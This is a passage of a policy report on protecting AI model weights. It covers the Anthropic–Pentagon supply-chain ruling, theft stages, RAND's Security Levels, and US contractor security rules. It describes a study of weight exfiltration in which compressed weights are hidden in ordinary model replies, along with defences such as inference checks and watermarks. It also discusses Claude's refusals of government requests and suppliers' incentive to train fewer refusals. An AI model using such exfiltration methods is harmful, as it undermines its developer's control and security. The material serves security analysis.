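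Holding the weights does not remove harmful behaviour already in them. After the government's lawyers dropped the claim about an off switch, they argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, a new model with harmful behaviour hidden in it. The Pentagon guards against this by testing each model before installing it, and the lawyers offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. They also conceded that Claude posed no more of this risk than any other "black box" model. An agency that is still suspicious can refuse updates and keep the version it knows, but that would make it even harder for a developer to replace a model that the developer now considers too permissive.

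### What the two courts decided

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it and had denied it a fair hearing. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the first of the two laws, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary".

The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one on September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That designation was made under a 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk. He noted that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. He also cited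 a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation then under way. The dispute had left the department unsure whether the model would perform as intended.

The Pentagon would still have faced Claude's trained refusals and the contract's restrictions if it had kept every copy in its own building, because the refusals are in the weights and the contract applies wherever the weights are. If the ruling stands, it may therefore do more to encourage suppliers to loosen weights than to encourage government custody of them, since a supplier that wants to avoid the same label has a reason to train fewer refusals into its models.

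An episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, suggests that retraining is not always necessary. The government's lawyers repeatedly told Judge Lin that Claude had refused requests there in 2025, when the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, and by its own account had almost resolved the problem. The court did not record how. If Anthropic did it by changing permissions, as seems likely for a commercial service, it could later have reversed the change.

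Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the appeals court. She had already criticised the designation at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, while Katsas had said he worried that the model was "still unpredictable". Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for important parts of its reading, even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

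Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing. The outcome will determine whether the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems on these grounds, but it won't give Anthropic a way to recall a copied weight file.

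### When loosening and custody come apart

A developer can train a version of its model to refuse less and serve it to an agency from its own machines. Changing the agency's account settings may not bring back the refusals, because the training changed the weights. But the developer can send the agency's requests to the ordinary model instead, which restores the ordinary refusals from the next request on. It can then delete the variant without anyone's permission. Until it does, a thief could still steal the file from the developer, and that copy would be as hard to recover as one stolen from an agency. Hosting limits the places where the file can be stolen to those the developer controls.

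The reverse case is an ordinary model whose weights a customer holds, such as OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos, assuming nobody has loosened it. If OpenAI wanted the weights back, it would have to ask the laboratory, unless the two have agreed on an undisclosed technical control. OpenAI has even less control over its open-weight models. It could take down its download page for gpt-oss-20b without affecting the copies people already have, including the one EdgeRunner AI used to build its loosened model.

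Whether a developer can recall a model depends on who holds the weights, and hardly at all on whether the model is helpful-only or an ordinary version trained to refuse. That difference matters once a copy has been stolen, because a thief has to do more work to get an ordinary model to help with a crime. If an agency moves a helpful-only model back to the developer's servers, the developer can recall it. If the agency keeps its own copy and replaces the helpful-only weights with ordinary ones, the developer still can't.

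## How weight files leave the sites that hold them

Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, so whoever holds a helpful-only model has to prevent the theft. The weights are harder to steal than a password or a customer list, because the file is very large and a thief probably needs nearly all of it. But the machines that run the model must hold all of its weights, and a government customer's machines may be in a rented data centre, a sealed laboratory or a vehicle.

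### The stages of a theft

A thief has to reach the system, obtain the file, move it out and escape notice while doing so.

An attacker might reach the system that stores the weights by breaking in over a network, logging in with a stolen password or getting hired. The defender can make this harder by limiting how many connections the system has and how many people can get near it.

Well-run sites encrypt stored weights, so an intruder who has reached the network still needs either the key or control of a machine that has already decrypted them. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, which makes the machines that run the model for users attractive targets.

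The thief then has to send the file over a network, copy it to a drive or carry off the machine. If defenders notice a network transfer halfway through, they can cut the connection and leave the thief with only part of the file, but if they notice it a week later, they can only investigate.

Some thieves skip stages. An administrator already has access to the system and perhaps to the file. A soldier who captures a computer holding the weights takes them off the site before anyone tries to read them.

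### RAND's list of attacks and its Security Levels

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies. The report lists 38 attack vectors, which are methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against other kinds of systems.

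RAND sorts 38 ways of attacking model weights into nine categories. Four are conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the access controls, and bypassing the main defences, for example by finding a forgotten backup. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation. The other four are unusual routes to data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting an employee.

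Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. A site can have excellent software and still lose the weights because a researcher kept a copy on a poorly guarded machine.

RAND also divides attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a Security Level to match each.

| Security Level | What a system at this level can do | Examples of the attackers |
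|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Probably stop amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Probably stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2) | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
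| SL4 | Probably stop most standard operations by leading cyber institutions (OC4) | State-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

Each of RAND's security levels (SLs) includes the measures of the levels below it, and the cost rises steeply. The benchmark is two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An organisation at SL2 may keep out a professional hacker, but its defences do not protect against its own staff.

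In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still ranks protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's priority operation.

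Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of a cross-industry group working towards SL5, estimated in *Security* that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3 in May 2025, and mentioned that some researchers still had weights on their laptops. This was a personal estimate, and the companies have had a year and a half to improve since. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights from crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, but others have made no public commitment.

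RAND wrote its recommendations for AI companies, though it also considered models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises, as an agency might. Nobody appears to have published a Security Level for any agency or contractor that holds weights.

### How long the file takes to move

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators in April 2026 that a leading model's weights probably take up several terabytes. Stealing them is therefore "non-trivial but possible", in the words of Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. The time a transfer takes follows from simple arithmetic:

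time = file size / (compression ratio × transfer rate)

A one-terabyte file (8 trillion bits), for example, takes about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second, a rate that might go unnoticed among a busy site's other traffic, it takes 93 days, or 9.3 days if the thief first compresses the file tenfold. A four-terabyte file would take four times as long in each case.

Size alone does not protect a file from theft. Toner described a breach earlier that month in which hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI companies.

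*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the speed of a theft affects what the defender can do. Exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of weights out of a protected system. If thousands of compromised servers each send a small piece, the theft may be over before anyone can react. A theft that takes days or weeks gives the security team time to step in, and one that takes years may deliver a model that is no longer worth much. That delay is less reassuring if the thief wants a model that doesn't refuse requests and would accept an old one.

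Rinberg and colleagues propose checking a model's replies against what the model should have produced, which would limit how much stolen data a thief could hide in them. They estimate that for a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out one terabyte a day, the check would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200. By the same arithmetic, compressing the file tenfold would cut that to about 20 days.

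### Compressing the file first

How far a thief can compress the weights therefore matters a good deal. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, usually by no more than a factor of four if they want to keep nearly all the quality, because they need a file that works well straight away. A thief can compress the file further and spend time repairing the damage after the theft.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests a scenario in which an intruder already controls a server and can read its unencrypted weights, but cannot plug in a drive. The intruder has to hide the weights in the model's ordinary replies to accounts the intruder controls. The study therefore covers moving the file out and escaping notice, and assumes the earlier stages have succeeded.

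Brown and colleagues compressed two small open-weight models, then trained them further to repair the damage. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, originally scored 56.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It scored 54.9% after compression from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and repair training on about a billion tokens (words or parts of words). They call this sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same repair training, about the same as guessing, so the compressed file must have preserved most of the original model's knowledge.

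The larger model, with 7 billion weights, did much worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight. It received only a twentieth as much repair training, which may account for some of the loss. At about 3 bits per weight it scored 65.5%, no better than with an existing compression method.

The paper's abstract gives a compression range of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". The evidence for the upper end is weaker because it comes from a 70-billion-weight model whose weights stayed numerically close to the originals at extreme compression ratios, but the researchers did not fully test what the compressed model could still do. If larger models are easier to compress, the leading ones are more exposed than these experiments show.

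Brown and colleagues also estimated how compression would affect the theft of a model with 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes. They assumed 32-fold compression, up to 200,000 accounts under the thief's control, and a 0.1% chance of detection each day. The following figures come from the paper's formula, using those assumptions at their most favourable to the thief.

| What each account receives | Time without compression | Time with compression | Chance of success without and with compression |
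|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | About 16 years | About 6 months | 0.2% and 83% |
| Text and one image a day | About 4 months | Under 4 days | 89% and over 99% |

Without compression, the text-only theft is almost certain to fail; with it, the theft is likely to succeed. With images, compression saves the thief months but hardly changes the chance of success, because the assumed chance of detection is so low. The researchers acknowledge that they held this chance constant however busy the intruder was, and that they left out the computation needed to compress the file on the victim's own server, which someone might notice. A 32-fold reduction would also clearly degrade their small model, whose score fell to 48.4% at roughly 28-fold.

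A classified network has no public accounts to hide data in, so this kind of theft mostly threatens models that a developer hosts for many users. Compression would still help a thief at an isolated site, because a compressed file would fit on a smaller drive and copy faster.

The researchers then tried three defences that change the weights. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. They also rearranged the weights at intervals, without altering the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. A thief can undo much of this rearrangement mathematically. The researchers easily restored one layer of a model, though recovering the whole model looked much harder.

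They preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived a modest amount of further training. They tested it on only one layer and did not try to remove it on purpose. A watermark can't stop a theft, but a developer that gave each agency a differently marked copy could work out which agency had lost its copy.

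### What each type of site leaves open

A network with an air gap has no connection to outside networks. The gap closes the route that the compression study examined, but several others remain.

| Route | Developer's cloud | Air-gapped network | Device in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Open, because users have to connect | Closed, apart from mistakes | Depends on the device's communications |
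| Removable media | Possible for the few people near the machines | The usual way in for files, and so a possible way out | Possible during loading and repair |
| Insiders | Staff of the developer and cloud provider | Administrators and contractors on the site | Crews and maintenance staff |
| Suppliers | Makers of software and hardware | The same, plus whoever installs and updates the model | The same, plus repair firms |
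| Capture | Unlikely | Unlikely outside a war or coup | A serious risk |

The developer's cloud is exposed to attackers anywhere in the world, but it is also where the developer can most easily watch for theft and limit outbound traffic. The risk depends largely on how widely the model has spread within it. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, notes that companies run them on rented chips, in shared data centres and in many locations, and that the same weights remain in place through millions of requests. This gives an intruder plenty of time to steal them. Simple mistakes can also expose data in the cloud. In 2023, Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token that granted more access than its staff had intended.

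Air-gapped networks are not fully isolated. Many secret and top-secret networks automatically test themselves for contact with the internet, and one expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communication events a year. Malware can also reach air-gapped networks on USB devices. According to RAND, the security company ESET counted 17 malware frameworks that did this over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. In 2008, a USB drive found in a car park at an American base in the Middle East infected US Defense Department computers.

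These cases mostly involve getting a small program in, and getting terabytes out is much harder. Researchers have made isolated computers leak information through sound and radio signals, but many experts consider these channels too slow for a full set of weights. The channels could carry an encryption key, which would help someone who had already copied the encrypted weights.

At an air-gapped site, a more plausible thief is someone with a portable drive. If the story about OpenAI's briefcases is true, someone carried the weights of o3 into Los Alamos by hand, and a copy could leave the same way. RAND's SL5 benchmark therefore adds strict rules on data transfer, so that even people with approved access can't take large amounts of data out of the room.

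RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant danger. A foreign state's recruiter can hide who they work for. An employee who thinks the organisation is too secretive might help a supposed campaigner for openness, and one who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help someone who claims to want to slow it down. An attacker can also get a person inside through a supplier. According to a news report that RAND cites, the operation that sabotaged Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz used several front companies to get one mechanic inside with a USB drive.

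The main risk to a device in the field, such as a computer aboard a drone, is capture. An enemy who recovers one can take it to a laboratory and work on it without interruption. Encryption helps, but RAND considers it insufficient alone against an attacker with physical access, and skilled state agencies can sometimes extract data even from specially protected hardware. A small device will probably hold a smaller and less capable model, which limits the loss.

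An air-gapped laboratory is probably the safest of these sites against a criminal working from another country. Its advantage over a well-run cloud is smaller against a state that can recruit an administrator or plant a contractor. The developer can't monitor the laboratory's machines, so the laboratory has to detect a theft on its own.

### Why more sites mean more risk

When an agency receives a copy, the developer normally keeps its own, so there is one more place to steal the model from. Suppose that *n* sites hold the weights and that each has the same chance *p* of losing a copy in a given year. Each site then has a chance of 1 − *p* of getting through the year safely. If the sites are independent, meaning that a theft at one doesn't make a theft at another any more or less likely, the chance that at least one of them loses a copy is:

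1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, ten sites have a 9.6% chance of at least one loss in a year. Over five years the chance is 39.5%, compared with 4.9% for a single site. The 1% is invented, and there is no public data to support a real estimate, so the example shows only how quickly small risks add up.

Real sites are not independent. Several agencies may use the same contractor to install and maintain their models, and an intruder who gets into that contractor's systems might reach the models at all of them. The theft of US federal personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management began with a credential stolen from a subcontractor. If one break-in would open all ten sites, they behave more like a single site, and with *p* still at 1% for each, the chance of at least one loss falls towards 1%. But a shared contractor also gives thieves an extra way in and a more valuable target, so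 *p* will probably be higher. The intruder may also steal several models instead of one.

Sites also differ in how secure they are. If nine of the ten sites each have a 0.1% chance of a loss and the tenth has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one loss is 10.8%, nearly all of it from the tenth site. Removing the weights from that site would reduce the chance to 0.9%, while making the other nine perfectly secure would reduce it only to 10%. A thief who can choose among the sites will also look for the weak one.

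Developers already keep helpful-only versions of their models for their own tests, so giving a government agency a copy of one may add little risk. If a developer has a 5% chance of losing its copy and a well-guarded agency has a 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one copy is lost rises only to about 5.5%. This reasoning fails if the agency or its contractor makes its own variant with fewer safeguards, because that file would otherwise not exist. It also fails if the agency's copy passes to less careful subcontractors.

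### Spying on AI developers

American officials and witnesses warned Congress and the public through much of 2026 that foreign spies are after AI companies. On December 8, the National Security Agency said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the companies and that it was working with them against the threat (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

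At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July, Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, argued that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies building leading models. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said American counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), the White House had told national security agencies to help protect AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum technology.

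David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, later gave the same committee a fuller account. He identified hacking, insiders and distillation as the three threats to the leading developers. He said their employees change jobs, travel, and work with contractors and cloud providers, which gives spies many places to start. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith wants defences to extend to those contractors and partners. He opened with an imagined war in which China uses a stolen American model, but he cited no real theft of weights.

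The confirmed cases involve secrets other than weights. Toner told senators that in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking more than 2,000 pages of confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips. Prosecutors also allege that a former OpenAI employee placed a recording device in an executive conference room, according to EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026).

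Many of the official complaints are about distillation. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of using it on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (quoted in Kelley, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). Anthropic had earlier attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through over 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese firms.

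Observers disagree about how much China gains from distilling American models. A joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of the country's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and points to their own innovation. She also stresses that distillation can't copy a model wholesale. A company that distils a public model can collect only the answers the model gives, so it would have trouble obtaining what an ordinary model refuses to explain, while someone who stole helpful-only weights would not.

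Witnesses at a House hearing on China in June also disagreed about the remedy. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a Chinese campaign that combines hacking, human spies and academic collaboration (IANS, *US warns China stealing AI secrets*, 2026). Other witnesses cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, 2026).

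The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights up to December 2025, although a few models had leaked. The warnings of 2026 did not add a confirmed case. This is only mildly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. On the other hand, officials who want larger counterintelligence budgets have a reason to describe the threat in strong terms, and attackers who are interested in AI companies may not be able to take terabytes from them.

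Nearly all of this testimony is about the AI companies. Foreign intelligence services have been trying to get into American agencies and defence contractors for much longer, and may already have people or malware inside some of them. If one of those organisations receives a model's weights, a spy already in place could reach them without breaking into an AI company.

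## Security rules for contractors and classified networks

Federal rules require agencies and their contractors to guard the information they hold for the government. Officials wrote most of these rules for documents, messages and databases. The rules protect a weights file strongly in some places and very little in others, and the main ones treat a helpful-only model the same as an ordinary one.

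### The rules that bind each holder

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse less. A copy goes to a cloud provider, then to a prime contractor (the company that signs the contract with the agency), then to a subcontractor, and finally to the agency.

Weights on the developer's own research machines are a trade secret, and no general federal standard sets out how to secure them. California's law on leading AI developers, in force since January 2026, requires the largest companies to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of security. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, thinks AI companies are responsible for safeguarding their models against exploitation, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026).

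A cloud provider that serves federal agencies normally needs authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). An assessor checks the service against a list of security controls. FedRAMP High, the strictest tier, has roughly 400 controls and is meant for unclassified data whose loss could do severe harm, such as law-enforcement records.

The Pentagon adds its own Impact Levels for cloud services. Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information (CUI), which a law or policy restricts even though it is not classified. Level 5 is for more sensitive CUI and for unclassified systems used in national security work. Level 6 is for data classified up to secret, and a provider at that level needs a separate network and staff with security clearances.

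FedRAMP and the Impact Levels apply only to the systems that handle government data. Such a system's access controls, logs and staff checks help protect a weights file stored on it, but not the developer's other copies on machines that never handle government data.

Contractors that keep controlled unclassified information on their own systems must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These include limiting who can log in and recording what users do. A standard clause in defence contracts makes the list binding and also requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and to pass these duties on to subcontractors that handle the information.

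The Pentagon checks that contractors comply through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). At Level 1, a company confirms every year that it meets 15 basic requirements. At Level 2, it assesses itself against all 110 requirements every three years and affirms its compliance annually. It can pass Level 2 conditionally with some requirements unmet, but must then meet them within 180 days.

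The first phase, which began on November 10, 2025, relied on self-assessment. The second, due a year later, would have required many companies to get a certificate from an independent assessor, but the Department of War suspended it on July 13, 2026. The department still requires self-assessments and will carry out some assessments itself. Government research had suggested that the certificate requirement would drive many businesses out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026), and estimates of small businesses' costs exceeded $7 billion.

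The review that followed was meant to take 60 days (Wakeman, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, 2026). By September the department had received more than 1,100 responses, over half of them in favour of the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

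During the pause, CMMC can require only self-assessment at the first two levels, even from companies that might attract foreign spies. It cannot apply its third level, which adds requirements designed to counter state-backed attackers and has government inspectors check them.

Companies that hold classified information must also follow the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual. The government examines who owns the company and clears its senior managers. Employees need a background investigation, and a work-related reason to see each item. The company must run an insider threat programme and get approval for every computer system that handles classified information.

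Agencies follow separate federal standards for their own systems. The strictest standards apply to national security systems, which include classified networks and some military and intelligence systems. The Department of Energy has its own security orders, so CMMC does not apply to OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos.

| Holder | Main rules | What the rules protect | Effect on a weights file |
|---|---|---|---|
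| Developer, on its research machines | Its own commitments; California's disclosure law | Public safety, in California's case | No federal minimum |
| Cloud provider | FedRAMP High; Impact Levels 4 to 6 | Agencies' data | Protects copies inside the authorised system |
| Prime contractor or subcontractor | NIST SP 800-171; CMMC | Unclassified contract information and CUI | Protects the file if it counts as such information or shares a system with it |
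| Cleared contractor | The industrial security manual | Classified information | Strong protection for copies on classified systems |
| Agency | Federal standards, strictest for national security systems | Government information and operations | Protects copies on the agency's systems |

### Whether weights count as protected information

Copies of the same weights file can have a different legal status depending on where they are held. Under the standard definition of controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the Department of War uses, the government must create or possess the information, or someone else must do so on its behalf, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or permit an agency to safeguard it. A developer that trains a commercial model at its own expense is not creating it on the government's behalf, so the weights on its own machines are probably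 not CUI.

If the developer gives an agency a copy, the government possesses the file, so the agency could treat it as CUI under an existing category, such as proprietary business information. The agency would then have to restrict access, but because that category exists to protect the company's commercial interests, it gives officials no reason to guard a helpful-only model more closely than an ordinary one.

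A custom variant fits the definitions more easily. CMMC also protects federal contract information, which includes non-public information "generated for the Government under a contract to develop or deliver a product". If a contractor trains a model to refuse less for an agency under such a contract, the resulting weights arguably meet that description. But a contractor that handles only federal contract information needs just the 15 basic security measures of Level 1. Even those might not apply to an ordinary model sold unchanged to everyone, because CMMC exempts contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products.

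Another clause, in DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules, forbids contractors from releasing unclassified information about their contracts without permission. The clause could stop a company from publishing a custom model, but it does not specify how the company should protect the model from theft.

Lawyers have similar trouble working out who owns model weights. The Pentagon's data rights rules determine what the government may do with material it receives, and they divide that material into computer software and technical data. According to an article in National Law Review, these categories apply to model weights "with difficulty — and sometimes not at all". A contractor that handles the contract badly may unintentionally give the government broad rights over a model. The agency could then copy the weights to more sites without asking.

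The executive order that governs most official secrets allows information to be classified only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and an official judges that disclosure would damage national security. A company's ordinary weights are therefore not classified while they stay with the company. Once someone loads a copy onto a classified network, security staff will generally treat the storage device as classified, whatever was on it before. The drives holding o3 at Los Alamos would come under strict rules on removal, even though OpenAI could keep an identical file in an ordinary data centre.

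Training a model on classified data probably changes the classification status of its weights. Language models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them, so a model trained on secret reports may contain secrets that a thief could extract. An agency would have good reason to classify the weights at the level of the most sensitive material in the training set. No published federal rule appears to settle how weights in general should be classified. If the agency did classify the weights, the developer could keep its own copy only at a cleared site.

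The legal protection a model receives therefore may not match the danger it poses. A model trained on secret maintenance records may have to stay in a vault even if it refuses every dangerous request, while a helpful-only model trained entirely on public text may need no special protection, even though it would be far more useful to a criminal. Nuclear weapons design information is a partial exception, because US law restricts it even when a private person produced it.

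### The 2025 law on AI security

Congress has passed one measure that deals directly with model weights, Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. The act became law on December 18, 2025, and the section requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires. The section's definition of covered technology includes "numerical parameters (including model weights)", according to the copy in the legal database AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The framework must address risks including theft, insider threats and tampering.

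The Pentagon must then amend its purchasing rules, or take similar action, to make contractors comply. The requirements will bind any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts a covered system under an agreement with the Pentagon. These would include a cloud company or integrator with such an agreement, and apparently a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only access.

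Section 1513 requires security to be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk of the technology "being stolen or tampered with". Officials could therefore demand more protection for a helpful-only model if they judged its theft more dangerous, even if it contained no government information. The section does not mention refusals, so officials would decide whether to do so. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems.

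The law gives the Pentagon a lot of room to move slowly. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) notes that it sets no deadline for completing the framework. CMMC itself took years to come into effect. The secretary must also weigh the security benefits against how much the framework would slow AI development and deployment.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, doubt that the department will strike this balance in favour of caution. They cite its January strategy memorandum, which contains the line "speed wins" and accepts the risks of "imperfect alignment" as smaller than those of moving too slowly. In June, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a review of purchasing procedures to acquire the most advanced models quickly. But it also calls for enhanced security in collaboration with the private sector, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

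The only fixed date in Section 1513 was June 16, 2026, when a progress update to Congress was due. After that date, *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that the framework's substance mattered more than the report. Neither the update nor a finished framework appears to be public. The law also directs the department to build on existing schemes, including CMMC, but the department paused CMMC's second phase four weeks after the June deadline.

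Even a finished framework would cover only the Pentagon's AI, not a model that the Department of Energy acquires for Los Alamos or one that CAISI receives for testing at the Department of Commerce.

Section 1512 of the act also requires a security policy for all AI used within the Pentagon and, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), a report by August 31, 2026. The report must identify gaps in current practice and recommend any further powers or money the department needs, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, as summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The guidance could help developers and contractors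 that want to improve their security, but it is not binding.

Some legislators want companies to report thefts of model weights specifically. The existing 72-hour rule applies to systems and data covered by defence contracts, so a developer might not have to report a theft from a research machine that held nothing belonging to the government. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, defines a "covered incident" to include the theft of model weights, unauthorised access to them and credible evidence of an attempt.

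In October she and Senator Jim Banks proposed a narrower bill on insider threats. It would require AI contractors to tell the Pentagon who has access to their weights and to report a theft within 72 hours of discovering it (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The bill applies to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, which would probably leave out many small contractors and subcontractors. The House Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027, *FY27 NDAA CITI PRINT FINAL*, contains a separate programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

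### How well contractors comply

Audits over several years have found that contractors fell short of the rules for unclassified information. In July 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the contractors it examined had not consistently used basic measures such as multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. In May 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported gaps in the Pentagon's own CUI systems, where the department had put in place between 70% and 79% of the requirements it had drawn up for CMMC.

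The Justice Department has used the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to pursue contractors that misstate their security. In March 2025 MORSECORP, a defence contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had rated its own security at 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant later put the score at −142, and MORSECORP did not correct the official record for almost a year. In May 2025 Raytheon and Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million over allegations that a Raytheon system used on defence contracts had lacked required protections between 2015 and 2021.

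Settlements give companies a reason to be honest, but they come years after the lapse. The MORSECORP case matters more now that self-assessment is the main check under CMMC. If a contractor holding model weights had a similar gap between its score and its defences, the Pentagon might not find out until a whistleblower complained or somebody stole the weights.

Only 1,042 of the about 76,598 organisations that needed Level 2 certification (1.4%) had completed it, according to Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*. LowerPlane's *CMMC 2.0* (2026) gives the same numbers for early 2026 and counts fewer than 600 active assessors, against a projected need of 2,000 to 3,000. Both sources are compliance businesses with an interest in alarming contractors, so their figures call for some caution. A company could also have met all 110 requirements and still been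 waiting for an assessor, since the certificate was not yet compulsory.

Other evidence suggests that the shortage of assessors was only part of the problem. *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two industry surveys from August, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, found contractors growing more confident about compliance while their ability to prove it lagged. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* attributes the pause partly to businesses' difficulty in meeting standards that already applied to them. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, conceded in its reply to the Pentagon's review that some companies applying to become assessors had failed to meet the standard themselves. However, it presented the successful applicants as proof that small businesses can meet the standard.

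Most contractors that responded to a survey by Redspin, another company in the field, were still working towards CMMC Level 2 or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

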